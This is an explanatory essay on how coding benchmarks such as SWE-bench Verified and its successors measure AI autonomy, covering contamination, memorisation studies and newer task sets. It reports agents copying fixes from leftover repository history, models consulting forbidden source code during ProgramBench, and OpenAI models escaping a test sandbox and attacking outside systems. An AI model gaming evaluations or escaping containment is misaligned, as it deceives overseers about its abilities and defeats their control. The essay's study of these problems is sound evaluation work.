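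High scores on Verified became hard to interpret. In a comment on LessWrong's *claude mythos system card preview*, one reader converted scores into time horizons using estimates of how long each repair had taken. Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8 percent became 6 hours and Mythos Preview's 93.9 percent became 34.4 hours, so a difference of about 65 bug repairs added more than a day to the horizon. The commenter had never published the method because nobody knew the highest score the benchmark allowed, and without that number the horizons "could really be anything".

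One of OpenAI's most serious findings about a model was in a different category, cybersecurity. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra as its first model with critical cybersecurity capability. OpenAI judges cybersecurity by different tests, which in earlier cards included hacking competitions and simulated break-ins. It had already connected cyberattacks to autonomy in its 2025 framework, warning that a model skilled at both hacking and long-range action might get past the sandboxes and monitoring used to contain it. A model's score for fixing Python bugs gives little indication of whether it could do that.

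### Public tests and private ones

The best argument for using a public benchmark in safety decisions is that outsiders can check the result. Anyone can download the tasks and tests in Verified, and organisations such as Epoch AI run released models on them. If outsiders got a much higher score than the one in a company's safety report, they would have evidence that the company's testing had failed to bring out the model's full ability. Outsiders cannot check scores on OpenAI PRs this way because it uses private code. A public benchmark also lets readers compare different companies' models, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal tests have no common scale.

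Outsiders usually have no access to the helpful-only version of a model or to the company's internal scaffold, so they could not have fully reproduced o3's score of 71 percent.

The objection to SWE-bench is that it measures too little. OpenAI made this point in 2024 when it called for other tests alongside SWE-bench, and it warned in the same post that models had probably seen public repositories during training. The results for o3 support the objection, since it did very well at fixing bugs but poorly at reproducing research.

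The private tests are therefore better evidence for the final judgement about AI research, and a public score is more useful for checking how well a company tests its models. But when a company relies on private tests, the public has to trust that it chose suitable tasks, drew out its models' full abilities and reported the results fairly. Thezvi commented that the 2023 framework relies on OpenAI to honour its spirit and not game the metrics, and outsiders are much less likely to notice such gaming when they cannot run the tests.

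## Memorised fixes and answers left in the test environment

The answers to a public benchmark like SWE-bench are public too, since the maintainers' fixes are on GitHub. A model can therefore pass a task without the skill that the task is meant to test, in at least three ways:

1. The model saw the fix during training and remembers it.
2. The agent comes across the fix while it works, in its copy of the repository or on the web.
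3. The model trained on many near-identical tasks from the same repositories, so it knows the patterns of this benchmark better than it knows how to repair software.

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has been exposed to its tasks or their solutions during training. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies such problems by which precautions fail to prevent them. Keeping a task secret stops a model from memorising it, but the task can still follow a familiar pattern, and an agent can still find an answer left in the test environment.

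### Naming a file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for signs of memorisation by withholding information that the models should have needed. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a repository's name and an issue's text, but no code or file list, and asked which file needed editing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76 percent of the Verified tasks.

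A right answer does not prove that a model remembers the fix. One scikit-learn issue concerns a class called `RidgeClassifierCV`, and the user's example imports it from `linear_model`, which is also the name of a folder in the project. Anyone who knows scikit-learn well could make a good guess. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on other sets of tasks, and also looked separately at issues that contained no file paths or import statements. Averaging the ten models' results in the paper's charts gives these figures:

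| Source of the tasks | Correct, all issues | Correct, issues without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| Verified (500 tasks) | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (200) | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories (217) | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular projects (245) | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The models did much better on SWE-bench tasks than on newer issues from the same repositories, as one would expect if they had seen the older fixes more often. But the newer bugs may be harder to locate. Most of them date from after the benchmark was collected in 2023, and models released in 2025 could have trained on some of those fixes too.

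Liang and colleagues draw two further conclusions that these averages hardly support. They argue that models memorised the Verified tasks in particular, but on issues without paths or imports Verified is less than two points ahead of the rest of SWE-bench. They also argue that models are biased towards the benchmark's 12 repositories, yet newer tasks from those repositories were no easier than tasks from other popular projects such as NumPy and pandas. (The paper's text gives higher scores for the newer tasks than its chart does, so this second comparison is uncertain.)

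In another experiment, they deleted the functions that the maintainers had changed to fix the bug and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in a model's answer also appeared in the maintainers' code. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9 percent on Verified, 28.7 percent on the rest of SWE-bench, 18.2 percent on the newer tasks and 13.9 percent on the other projects. A clear issue makes a bug easier to find but rarely determines the exact wording of the code, so differences in clarity explain this gap less well.

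A model might also have memorised the old, faulty function, most of which the fix leaves unchanged. The Claude models' answers on Verified were slightly closer to the repaired version than to the faulty one, while most models' answers on the newer tasks were closer to the faulty one.

In the last experiment, the models saw only the code just before the changed lines, without the issue, and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6 percent of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7 percent. These matches suggest memorisation but don't establish it, because the researchers report no comparison with unfamiliar tasks, and many of the changes are so short that a model could sometimes guess them from the preceding code.

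A model that has memorised a fix might have been able to work it out anyway, so none of these results measures how many points memorisation adds to a score.

### Removing the suspect tasks

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the effect of memorisation on scores by excluding the tasks whose fixes a model had probably trained on. Their software identifies these tasks in two stages.

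It first tests whether the model trained on the repository. Companies seldom disclose this, so BenchChecker looks for words that recur in the repository but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the code before them. It gives the model that preceding code and checks whether the model produces the word. Suppose that a model guesses a share P₀ of such words in repositories it has never seen. The chance that it would get at least k of n words right by guessing is

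p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

If P₀ is 0.1, a model has only about a 1 percent chance of guessing six or more words out of 20, so six hits would be good evidence that it had seen the repository. (The actual test gives more weight to words that are rarer and harder to predict.)

In the second stage, which doesn't involve the model, BenchChecker searches the repository as it stood at the end of the model's training period for the code in the gold patch. If the search is inconclusive, it puts the later version of that code into the old program and runs the task's tests. A task counts as contaminated if the fix, or something equivalent, was still in the repository at the end of the training period.

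Wu and colleagues tested the method on three open models whose training data they could inspect. On Verified, it identified about 98 percent of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged at most a tenth of the clean ones. They then applied it to the public leaderboards. Every closed model they analysed appeared to have trained on all the repositories, and for most of the top ten submissions, only 174 of Verified's 500 tasks counted as clean. When the contaminated tasks were removed, scores in the top ten fell by up to 11.8 percent on Verified and up to 55.9 percent on the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench.

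These percentages are relative to the original score, which makes the two benchmarks look more different than they are:

| Submission with the largest drop | All tasks | Clean tasks | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified: OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 352 of 500 (70.4%) | 108 of 174 (62.1%) | 8.3 | 11.8% |
| Multi-SWE-bench: SWE-agent with Llama 4 | 20 of 128 (15.6%) | 4 of 58 (6.9%) | 8.7 | 55.9% |

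The two drops are almost equal in percentage points, and the larger relative drop depends on only four solved tasks. Wu and colleagues found that the relative drop on Verified shrank from 42.5 percent for GPT-4 to 10.3 percent for GPT-5, and concluded that newer models generalise better, but the drop in percentage points shrank only from 9.5 to 7.4. Contamination may still help newer models on nearly as many tasks as before, while accounting for a smaller share of their higher scores.

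The largest drops on Verified were on tasks that developers had estimated would take one to four hours, where all ten submissions lost at least 20 percent of their score. If models rely more on memory when the work is hard, that would matter for judging autonomy, because long tasks provide the most evidence of it. But there are only 42 such tasks. The leading submission resolved 10 of the 17 contaminated ones and 9 of the 25 clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The other nine submissions add little evidence, because they attempted the same tasks.

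Part of the overall drop also comes from the clean set having a larger share of long tasks. Tasks that take more than an hour make up 15 percent of the clean set, compared with 9 percent of Verified. If the OpenHands submission had kept the same success rate within each length group, its score would still have fallen by about 3 of the 8.3 points it lost.

The clean tasks may also have been harder to begin with. Most of the fixes are older than the models' training data, so a task usually counts as clean because maintainers later removed or rewrote the fix, which may be a sign that the code was difficult to repair. If so, BenchChecker overstates the effect of memory. It could also understate the effect, because a model may have seen a supposedly clean fix in an older copy of the repository or in a GitHub discussion.

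A model can still fail a task after training on its fix. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that all of the top ten submissions failed, even though the fix had probably been in the training data. In 16 of them, the agent had looked for the bug in the wrong place.

### Repositories that contained the answer

In September 2025 researchers noticed that the test environment contained the fix, so some agents hadn't needed to remember it. When SWE-bench resets a repository for a task, it is supposed to hide every later change in the repository's history, but the software that did this missed some. An agent that searched the full history could find the fix and copy it, and the logs of several runs showed agents doing so.

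The SWE-bench team described the flaw as an ordinary bug and repaired it. They said it had affected a tiny fraction of runs and seemed to involve only more recent models. This was a rough estimate, because an exact count would require searching the log of every run, and many companies had submitted patches without logs.

Cognition had already deleted later changes from Devin's repositories in March 2024 for this reason. Weaker agents seldom explored the history, which is probably why they didn't exploit the flaw. Programmers often read old changes to learn why code looks as it does, so exploring the history is not suspicious in itself. In real work, however, the history contains no future fix, so a pass obtained this way doesn't show whether the agent could have repaired the code.

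The remedy is to remove the later history and cut off the network. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, replaces the whole history with a single snapshot before a run and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks the internet except for approved software package sources. Cursor reran SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI also found answers that agents could access. It reports a growing gap between scores under these rules and scores under the standard rules. Cursor has its own private benchmark to promote, so independent confirmation would be useful.

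Blocking the network matters because the answers are easy to find online. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 web searches for 20 tasks from a small version of Verified. Thirty-five searches returned a page related to the task, and seven led directly to the solution. An agent with web access could find these pages too, but the searches don't show that any agent did.

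These precautions make the test less realistic, because programmers do normally look things up. Angulo and colleagues point out that whether an agent found the answer depends on the run, so a benchmark's creators can't certify other people's scores in advance. Whoever reports a score has to check the logs, and Angulo and colleagues do not accept telling the agent not to look as a substitute. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked outside systems, although accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them an answer key.

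### Practising on tasks of the same form

Developers can also train a model on tasks like those in SWE-bench without using any from the benchmark. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith are two public training sets for this purpose. SWE-Gym uses real issues, while SWE-smith plants bugs in working code, which yields far more tasks. Agents attempt the tasks, and developers train a model on the runs that succeed. Both sets leave out the benchmark's 12 repositories.

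Such training is legitimate in itself, because repairing bugs is a useful skill and a model that practises on one project and then repairs another has learned something general. The Princeton team similarly trained SWE-Llama in 2023 on issues from 37 other repositories.

The case is less clear when the practice tasks come from the benchmark's own repositories. A model trained on thousands of other Django bugs may have become very good at fixing Django bugs. Its score would then be a fair guide for someone who works on Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified, but a poor guide for a company with its own private code. Training on the test tasks or their fixes is clearly unacceptable, because the score no longer predicts performance even on other bugs in the same project.

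Practice on other repositories can also make the score misleading if people treat it as a measure of autonomy in general. Such practice prepares a model for tidy, clearly described repairs, so the score could rise faster than the model's ability to do messier work alone.

A developer can fit a system to the benchmark without training a model. SWE-rebench, a project that collects fresh tasks from GitHub, warns that developers often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench. If they try 20 prompts on the same tasks and keep the best one, some of the gain will be specific to those tasks.

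Angulo and colleagues suggest a way to detect a model's reliance on familiar patterns. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that should not affect the skill being tested, such as new names, then reports the scores with and without them. A drop larger than chance would be evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on familiar patterns.

### The case for doubt

Yang and colleagues object that researchers often treat an opportunity to cheat as proof of cheating. They examined nine combinations of benchmark and agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on many benchmarks. For each, they asked whether answers could have reached the agent through training, a search during the run, or the prompts and scaffold. They could not rule out any of these 27 possibilities, but they had decided in advance that missing evidence would never count as proof of safety. They confirmed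 leaks in only four of the nine combinations, all through the prompts or scaffold and none on SWE-bench.

They also repeated the file-naming experiment with a better comparison. They paired each Verified task with another bug fix from the same repository, of similar date, length and complexity, and dropped both if either issue gave away the file. That left 100 pairs. Each model could name up to three files:

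| Model | Verified | Matched tasks | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 | −3 to 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 | −7 to 21 |

Both intervals include zero, so the gaps could be due to chance. If they are real, the quality of the issues could explain them, because OpenAI's developers had screened Verified for clear descriptions and nobody had screened the matched tasks.

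This is a good reason to doubt that Liang and colleagues measured memorisation of the Verified tasks, but it is not evidence that memorisation is rare. An interval that reaches 23 points is consistent with a large effect. The matched fixes were also public before GPT-4.1's training ended, and if the model had memorised both groups equally well, this comparison would show no gap.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce the fix. Human reviewers judged that five answers did, but the automatic scorer detected only one of these, so the team drew no conclusion from the test.

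### Telling recall from skill

A better experiment would change what a model can recognise without changing the bug. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this by disguising the repositories in Verified. They reworded the issues, replaced the names of files, functions and classes (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug so that it behaved the same. They then ran four models in mini-SWE-agent:

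| Model | Original | New names only | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | Not reported | 42.3% |

Changing the names caused most of the drop in performance, and rewording the issue had almost no effect. The agents spent much longer exploring the disguised code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

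The new names may have made the code harder to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's score stayed at 17.3 percent, which suggests that the disguise wasn't the problem. But it solved only 19 tasks, so a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden a drop that small.

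The experiment also can't separate memory of a fix from knowledge of a project. A programmer who had worked on Django for years would slow down too if someone renamed everything in it. Her knowledge makes her better at working on Django, but it wouldn't help much with a company's private code.

A larger version of this experiment could come closer to an answer. Testers would need several hundred tasks from after the model's training, and older tasks matched to them by repository, length and clarity. Regularly refreshed task sets could supply the new ones. Testers would then disguise both groups. If disguising the tasks lowered the score much more on the old ones, familiarity would be the likely reason. To find out whether the model was recalling particular fixes, testers could change the required behaviour slightly, so that the maintainers' original patch would fail. A model that still submitted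 that patch would be recalling the old fix instead of solving the changed task.

AI companies could test for memorised fixes more directly than outsiders can. They can search their training data for the fixes, and they can train two otherwise identical models, one with the fixes and one without, and compare the scores.

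## Successors beyond Python bug fixes

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) puts the leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified at 97 percent on 1 September 2026. That leaves little room to show which of two new models is better. Verified also covers little of a programmer's work. Its tasks are all in Python, come from 12 projects, date from 2023 or earlier and mostly ask for short repairs. Since October 2024, researchers and companies have built benchmarks that each remove one or two of these limits. An agent's success is harder to judge on benchmarks that move further from bug repair.

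### More languages and pictures

The SWE-bench team released its first extension, SWE-bench Multimodal, in October 2024. The SWE-bench website lists 480 tasks for it, whose issues include pictures. The tasks come from JavaScript libraries for things like charts, maps and web pages, where users often include a screenshot when they report a fault. In the first results, the best agent, SWE-agent, resolved 12 percent of the tasks.

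Three benchmarks from 2025 add programming languages and keep SWE-bench's method of using real issues, maintainers' fixes and hidden tests. The sizes below come from a comparison by the data company Snowflake, except Multilingual's, which comes from SWE-bench.

| Benchmark | Builder | Tasks | Projects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench | ByteDance | 1,632 | 39 | 7 |
| SWE-PolyBench | Amazon | 2,110 | 21 | 4 |
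| SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench team | 300 | 42 | 9 |

SWE-PolyBench also reports whether the agent found the right part of the code, which shows how far a failed attempt got.

The same mistake can fail more tests in languages such as Java, C++ and Rust than in Python, because programs in those languages have to compile before any test can run. If a patch calls a function that doesn't exist, a Python program fails only the tests that reach that line, while a Rust program doesn't compile, so every test fails.

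*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) put the best early result on Multi-SWE-bench at 19.32 percent, when the best agents resolved over 60 percent of Verified. The gap didn't last on every multilingual set. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* page, which collects published scores, lists 96.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a figure Anthropic reported itself. If it is right, Multilingual is about as close to its ceiling as Verified. Adding languages made the test broader, but its tasks still involve fixing described faults, and models that became good at this in Python seem to have become good at it in other languages too.

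### Fresh tasks from an automatic pipeline

Multi-SWE-bench took 68 annotators about a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. At that pace, a benchmark's tasks are old by the time it is released, and models may already have trained on the fixes. SWE-bench-Live, from Microsoft, and SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, were designed to keep adding tasks with little or no human work.

SWE-bench-Live started in May 2025 with 1,319 Python tasks from 93 repositories, all based on issues written since January 2024. A month later it listed 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories. Finding issues with a fix and a test is easy to automate, but installing each project as it stood on the day of the bug is much harder, and the Princeton team had spent months doing it by hand.

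Microsoft gave this job to agents, in a system called RepoLaunch. Suppose that a user of a Python library reported a bug in March 2024, and that the maintainers fixed it and added a test a week later. RepoLaunch turns this into a task as follows:

1. A model looks through the repository for files likely to explain the installation, such as the README and the settings for the project's automatic tests.
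2. It chooses a starting system from what these files say, for instance a Docker image with Python 3.11.
3. An agent installs the library from the command line, reads the errors and tries again. It may search the web for help.
4. Another agent works out how to run the existing tests and runs them. If they fail, it sends the results back to the installing agent. If they pass, RepoLaunch saves the whole system as a new image.
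5. Software adds the maintainers' new test and runs everything with and without their fix, several times. The task stays only if it has a fail-to-pass test and every round gives the same results.

Old projects often break during installation because of the packages they depend on. A project might list NumPy, a package for numerical work, as a requirement without specifying a version. An installer run in 2025 would then fetch the newest version, which lacks some functions that older code used, because NumPy 2.0 removed them in June 2024. Zhang and colleagues therefore routed the installer through a proxy that offers only package versions released before the date of the old code.

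In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the system to six more language groups and to Windows. For Linux, they began with 4,800 pull requests and ended with 612 tasks, about one in eight, though another passage in the paper gives 431. Each finished task took about three runs at an average of $1.70 in model fees, or roughly $5 in total. Oliva and colleagues estimate that labelling a task by hand costs around $100, excluding installation.

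In Li and colleagues' tests on these tasks, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of agent software. Average scores ranged from 20.6 to 35.8 percent across six models, with GPT-5.5 the highest, but only from 27.9 to 29.6 percent across three agents.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) uses a cheaper method, in which a model reads the installation files, writes up to three installation recipes, and uses the error messages to correct any that fail. About 450,000 pull requests yielded 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. Most of these tasks are used for training. The benchmark began with 294 tasks and had grown to 860 by June 2026, according to *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026). A later collection, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), covers multiple programming languages.

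Nebius runs every model itself, five times, with the same simple scaffold and prompt. It also marks any result where a task is older than the model. The scores that companies report on SWE-bench Verified when they launch a model have neither safeguard.

### What automation costs in task quality

Automatic installation favours software that is easy to install. Badertdinov and colleagues got a working recipe for at least one task in only 31 percent of repositories. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), which used a different system, reports correct historical setups for 20 to 30 percent of repositories. Many of RepoLaunch's failures were large projects that ran out of time or memory. Projects that are hard to build are common in companies, and an agent working there would have to handle them.

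Nobody reads all the tasks, either. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the labels that OpenAI's developers had given when they screened SWE-bench, then had it label new tasks. They checked it against 413 human labels for each question. The last column here shows how often someone would be right by always giving the more common answer:

| Question | Model's accuracy | Always the common answer |
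|---|---|---|
| Would the repair take over an hour? | 81% | 76% |
| Do the tests judge the repair fairly? | 67% | 56% |
| Is the issue clear enough? | 79% | 80% |

The model was no more accurate at judging whether issues were clear than a rule that labels every issue clear. It may still be useful as a filter because it catches some unclear issues, though it also rejects clear ones. The low agreement between OpenAI's developers showed that the human labels are also unreliable, so no model could match them closely. Even so, SWE-rebench must contain many tasks that human reviewers would have removed.

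Zhang and colleagues ran OpenHands, an open-source agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same settings on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench-Live, which uses fresh tasks. The agent resolved 43.2 percent of the Verified tasks but only 19.25 percent of the Live tasks. The researchers suggest that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench.

Screening could explain a gap this large without any overfitting. GPT-4o's score also roughly doubled from the original, unscreened SWE-bench to Verified. It would be fairer to compare new unscreened tasks with old unscreened ones. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* does this for two new sets, using agents running GPT-4o mini, and finds almost no difference. One agent scored 8.4 and 8.9 percent on the new sets and 8.2 percent on SWE-bench. A stronger model might have shown a larger gap, since it would have memorized more of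 the old tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the agent did better on new issues from SWE-bench's repositories (22.96 percent) than on issues from other repositories (18.89 percent), but the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points. Its success rate was roughly level across issues from early 2024 to early 2025, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have trained on many fixes from the start of that period and hardly any from the end. Memory of particular fixes probably accounts for little of the gap on SWE-bench-Live.

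Requiring fresh tasks also limits their number. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that the February 2026 batch had 57 tasks and that Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3 percent. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, while the top six models were within 4.4 points of each other. SWE-rebench then moved to larger, less frequent batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes the next one, which had 110 tasks from March to May. A larger batch ranks models more reliably but takes longer to collect, so more of its tasks may be older than the newest model.

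### Making code faster

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency ask an agent to make working code run faster, so success is a matter of degree rather than the pass or fail of a bug fix. Researchers at UC Berkeley built GSO, and collaborations between universities and companies built the other two. All three use changes that maintainers made to speed up their own projects. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) describes discarding any change that adds new behaviour, while SWE-bench requires a new test, so the two benchmarks share no tasks.

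Suppose that a calculation takes 10 seconds. The maintainers got it down to 2 seconds, a speedup of 5, and an agent gets it down to 4 seconds, a speedup of 2.5. GSO gives the agent nothing, because an answer counts only if it is correct and at least about as fast as the maintainers' version. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit through the ratio of the two speedups:

SR = agent's speedup / maintainers' speedup = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5

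It then combines the N tasks with a harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down strongly:

score = N / Σ (1 / max(SR, 0.001))

An agent could match the maintainers on 497 of the 498 tasks and still score about 0.33. If the maintainers made the code in the last task 1,000 times faster and the agent's patch is wrong, the patch counts as no speedup and its SR is 0.001. The score is then 498 / (497 + 1,000). Under GSO's rule, the same work would score 99.8 percent.

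This happens in practice. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined public results up to April 2026, including these:

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | Median SR on SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.986 |
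| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.497 |

Opus 4.5 nearly matched the maintainers on the median task, but its overall score was 0.225, where 1 would mean matching them. A single task with an SR of 0.00134 lowered that score from about 0.34. Among the eight models on both leaderboards, GPT-5 ranked second under SWE-fficiency's rule and seventh on GSO.

Heavy penalties can make sense, because a company may care more about avoiding one disaster than about many small gains. But the score then depends mostly on the worst few tasks. Chen and colleagues found that ten tasks carried between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of the weight.

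They also checked whether the maintainers' own improvements still counted as improvements. Running times vary with the processor, the state of its memory and whatever else the machine is doing. Chen and colleagues ran every reference change three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and applied each benchmark's own rule for admitting a task:

| Benchmark | Rule | Faster in all 12 runs | Rule met in all 12 runs |
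|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | Each speed test runs at least 1.2 times faster, with some exceptions | 91 of 102 | 39 of 102 |
| SWE-Perf | A statistical test supports a gain of more than 5% | 48 of 140 | 11 of 140 |
| SWE-fficiency | The gain exceeds twice the usual variation between runs | 470 of 498 | 411 of 498 |

The 63 GSO tasks that fell short may still be useful, because meeting the rule in all twelve runs is a strict requirement. If every GSO task had an independent 92 percent chance of meeting the rule in each run, only about 37 percent of tasks would meet it in all twelve, close to the 38 percent that Chen and colleagues found. The typical GSO change also cuts running time by 54 percent, so most tasks have a real improvement to aim at.

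SWE-Perf's problem is more serious. Its median change was 0.03 percent, far smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so a model's score on most of these tasks would be largely noise. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because SWE-Perf times the project's existing unit tests, which may hardly use the code the maintainers improved.

Agents have improved quickly on the sounder tasks. In GSO's first results in 2025, no agent scored above 5 percent. By April 2026, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the maintainers on 384 of the 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency that survived the replay. No single agent did that well, since the count takes the best of the ten submissions for each task. The agents also had help, because these benchmarks often identify the slow code or supply the workload. An engineer usually has to find out first which part of a large system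 is slow and whether speeding it up would matter.

### The command line, paid jobs and competing programs

Terminal-Bench, from Stanford University and the Laude Institute, includes tasks beyond changing a repository. It gives the agent a computer with a command line and an instruction, such as to build a program from its source or train a small model. Tests then check the state of the machine after the agent finishes. The original set of May 2025 had 80 tasks, and version 2.0, released that November, has 89. Kadam lists Terminal-Bench, along with GSO and SWE-fficiency, among the benchmarks that dominate model launches in 2026. Its tasks are closer to the server setup that worried METR in 2023, although someone still writes each instruction and decides in advance what the finished machine should look like.

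OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in February 2025, puts a price on each task. It consists of 1,488 jobs from the freelance site Upwork that together paid $1 million. In some, the model writes code, which OpenAI grades by running the whole application as a user would. In the others, the model acts as a manager choosing among freelancers' proposals, and is correct if it picks the one the real manager picked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first results, completing tasks worth about $400,000. This total suggests economic value more directly than a resolve rate does, but clients pay freelancers to ask questions and deal with complaints as well as to write code that passes tests.

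In CodeClash, which the SWE-bench team released in November 2025, models get a goal but no list of things to build. Each model maintains a program that plays a game such as poker against the other models' programs. After every round, it can study the records, decide what went wrong and change its code. Models succeed by winning, so nobody has to write hidden tests, and a better program can always earn a better result. However, a win rate depends on the opponents, so scores from different tournaments aren't directly comparable. The team therefore also tested the best models against a fixed program by an expert programmer, and they lost every round. The models' codebases also grew messier as the rounds went on.

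### Rebuilding a program from scratch

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026), from Meta, Stanford and Harvard, gives agents no existing code to work from. They get a finished program and its user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. They can run the original but not read its code. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

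One of the easier tasks is gron, a small tool that turns JSON, a common data format, into lines that are easy to search. An agent might begin by giving it a short record:

```
$ echo '{"name": "Ann", "age": 30}' | gron
json = {};
json.age = 30;
json.name = "Ann";
```

This shows that gron sorts fields alphabetically. The agent might then try a field called `first name` to see how gron handles the space, which it writes as `json["first name"]`. It would also have to try empty lists, accented letters, broken input and each documented option. Then it chooses a programming language, decides how to organise the code, and writes the code and a build script.

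To grade the result, the harness runs the new program on hidden inputs and compares its output, error codes and files with the original's. It doesn't check how the code is written, which avoids the kind of unfair test that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Tests can fairly require the output's exact wording, because the agent can find it by running the original.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the hidden tests while studying the source code. Software rejected tests that the original program failed or that a dummy program could pass. The median task has 770 tests. On average, the hidden tests exercise about 80 percent of a program's lines, compared with 57 percent for the projects' own tests. A program that passes could still behave incorrectly in ways the tests don't cover. It could also be far slower than the original, because speed isn't scored.

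None of the nine models tested resolved any task, partly because a program must pass every test. If each of 770 tests had an independent 99.9 percent chance of passing, the program would fail more than half the time. But this requirement explains only a little of the result, since even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on only six programs, or 3 percent of tasks.

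Epoch AI reached a more favourable conclusion from MirrorCode, its own smaller program-recreation test, in a 2026 report titled "Evidence AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". ProgramBench's zero is therefore better read as a result for the models, tasks and limits tested than as proof that no model can rebuild a program.

How the attempts ended is more informative about autonomy. The agents had up to six hours and 1,000 steps, yet in 98.1 percent of runs they chose to submit work that was always incomplete or wrong somewhere. GPT-5.4 typically used 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one step. ProgramBench requires an agent to judge whether it has checked enough, whereas on SWE-bench it can stop after a plausible small repair and often be right. These agents judged badly or didn't try. Yang and colleagues used the simple mini-SWE-agent, so a better scaffold or a prompt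 that demanded more testing could change some of these results.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with internet access, telling the models that looking up the source code was forbidden. A panel of nine model judges flagged cheating in 36 percent of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of these models' tasks. The researchers concluded that cutting off the internet was the only dependable safeguard. Even offline, though, a model may remember the source code of a famous program. When the models had to use a different programming language from the original's, the two Opus models did noticeably worse, which may be a sign of such memory, but the GPT models did slightly better.

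### Grading without a fixed answer

ProgramBench can use strict tests because the original program fully specifies what the new one should do. Most requests to programmers are less complete. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* illustrates the difficulty with a request to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, fetch missing details from Google Books. The version of this task in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, is 6,008 characters long and mentions about 39 names from the code. It needs this detail because the hidden tests call functions by name. Snorkel AI's version is a 639-character chat message with no such names.

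Fixed tests can't grade the short version fairly, because two good solutions may behave the same but otherwise have nothing in common. Snorkel AI instead has an agent read each submission and write tests to fit it, following an expert's instructions. Other checks cover code quality, such as whether a patch is far longer than necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 led the leaderboard with 24 percent.

When tests adapt to the answer, two equally good patches may face different tests, which adds a new source of error. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) explains that in July 2026 Snorkel AI began running each model three times and replaced its single model judge with a panel, both to reduce variation in results.

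Some programming work produces no code. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 questions about how large systems behave. In one, a user of the testing tool k6 sees connection times of exactly zero and suspects a measurement fault. A good answer explains, among other things, that k6 reused an open connection and so didn't need to make a new one. Experts wrote an average of 12.3 such points per question, and a model checks whether an answer includes them. An answer passes only if it includes all of them, and the best models passed on about 30 percent of questions.

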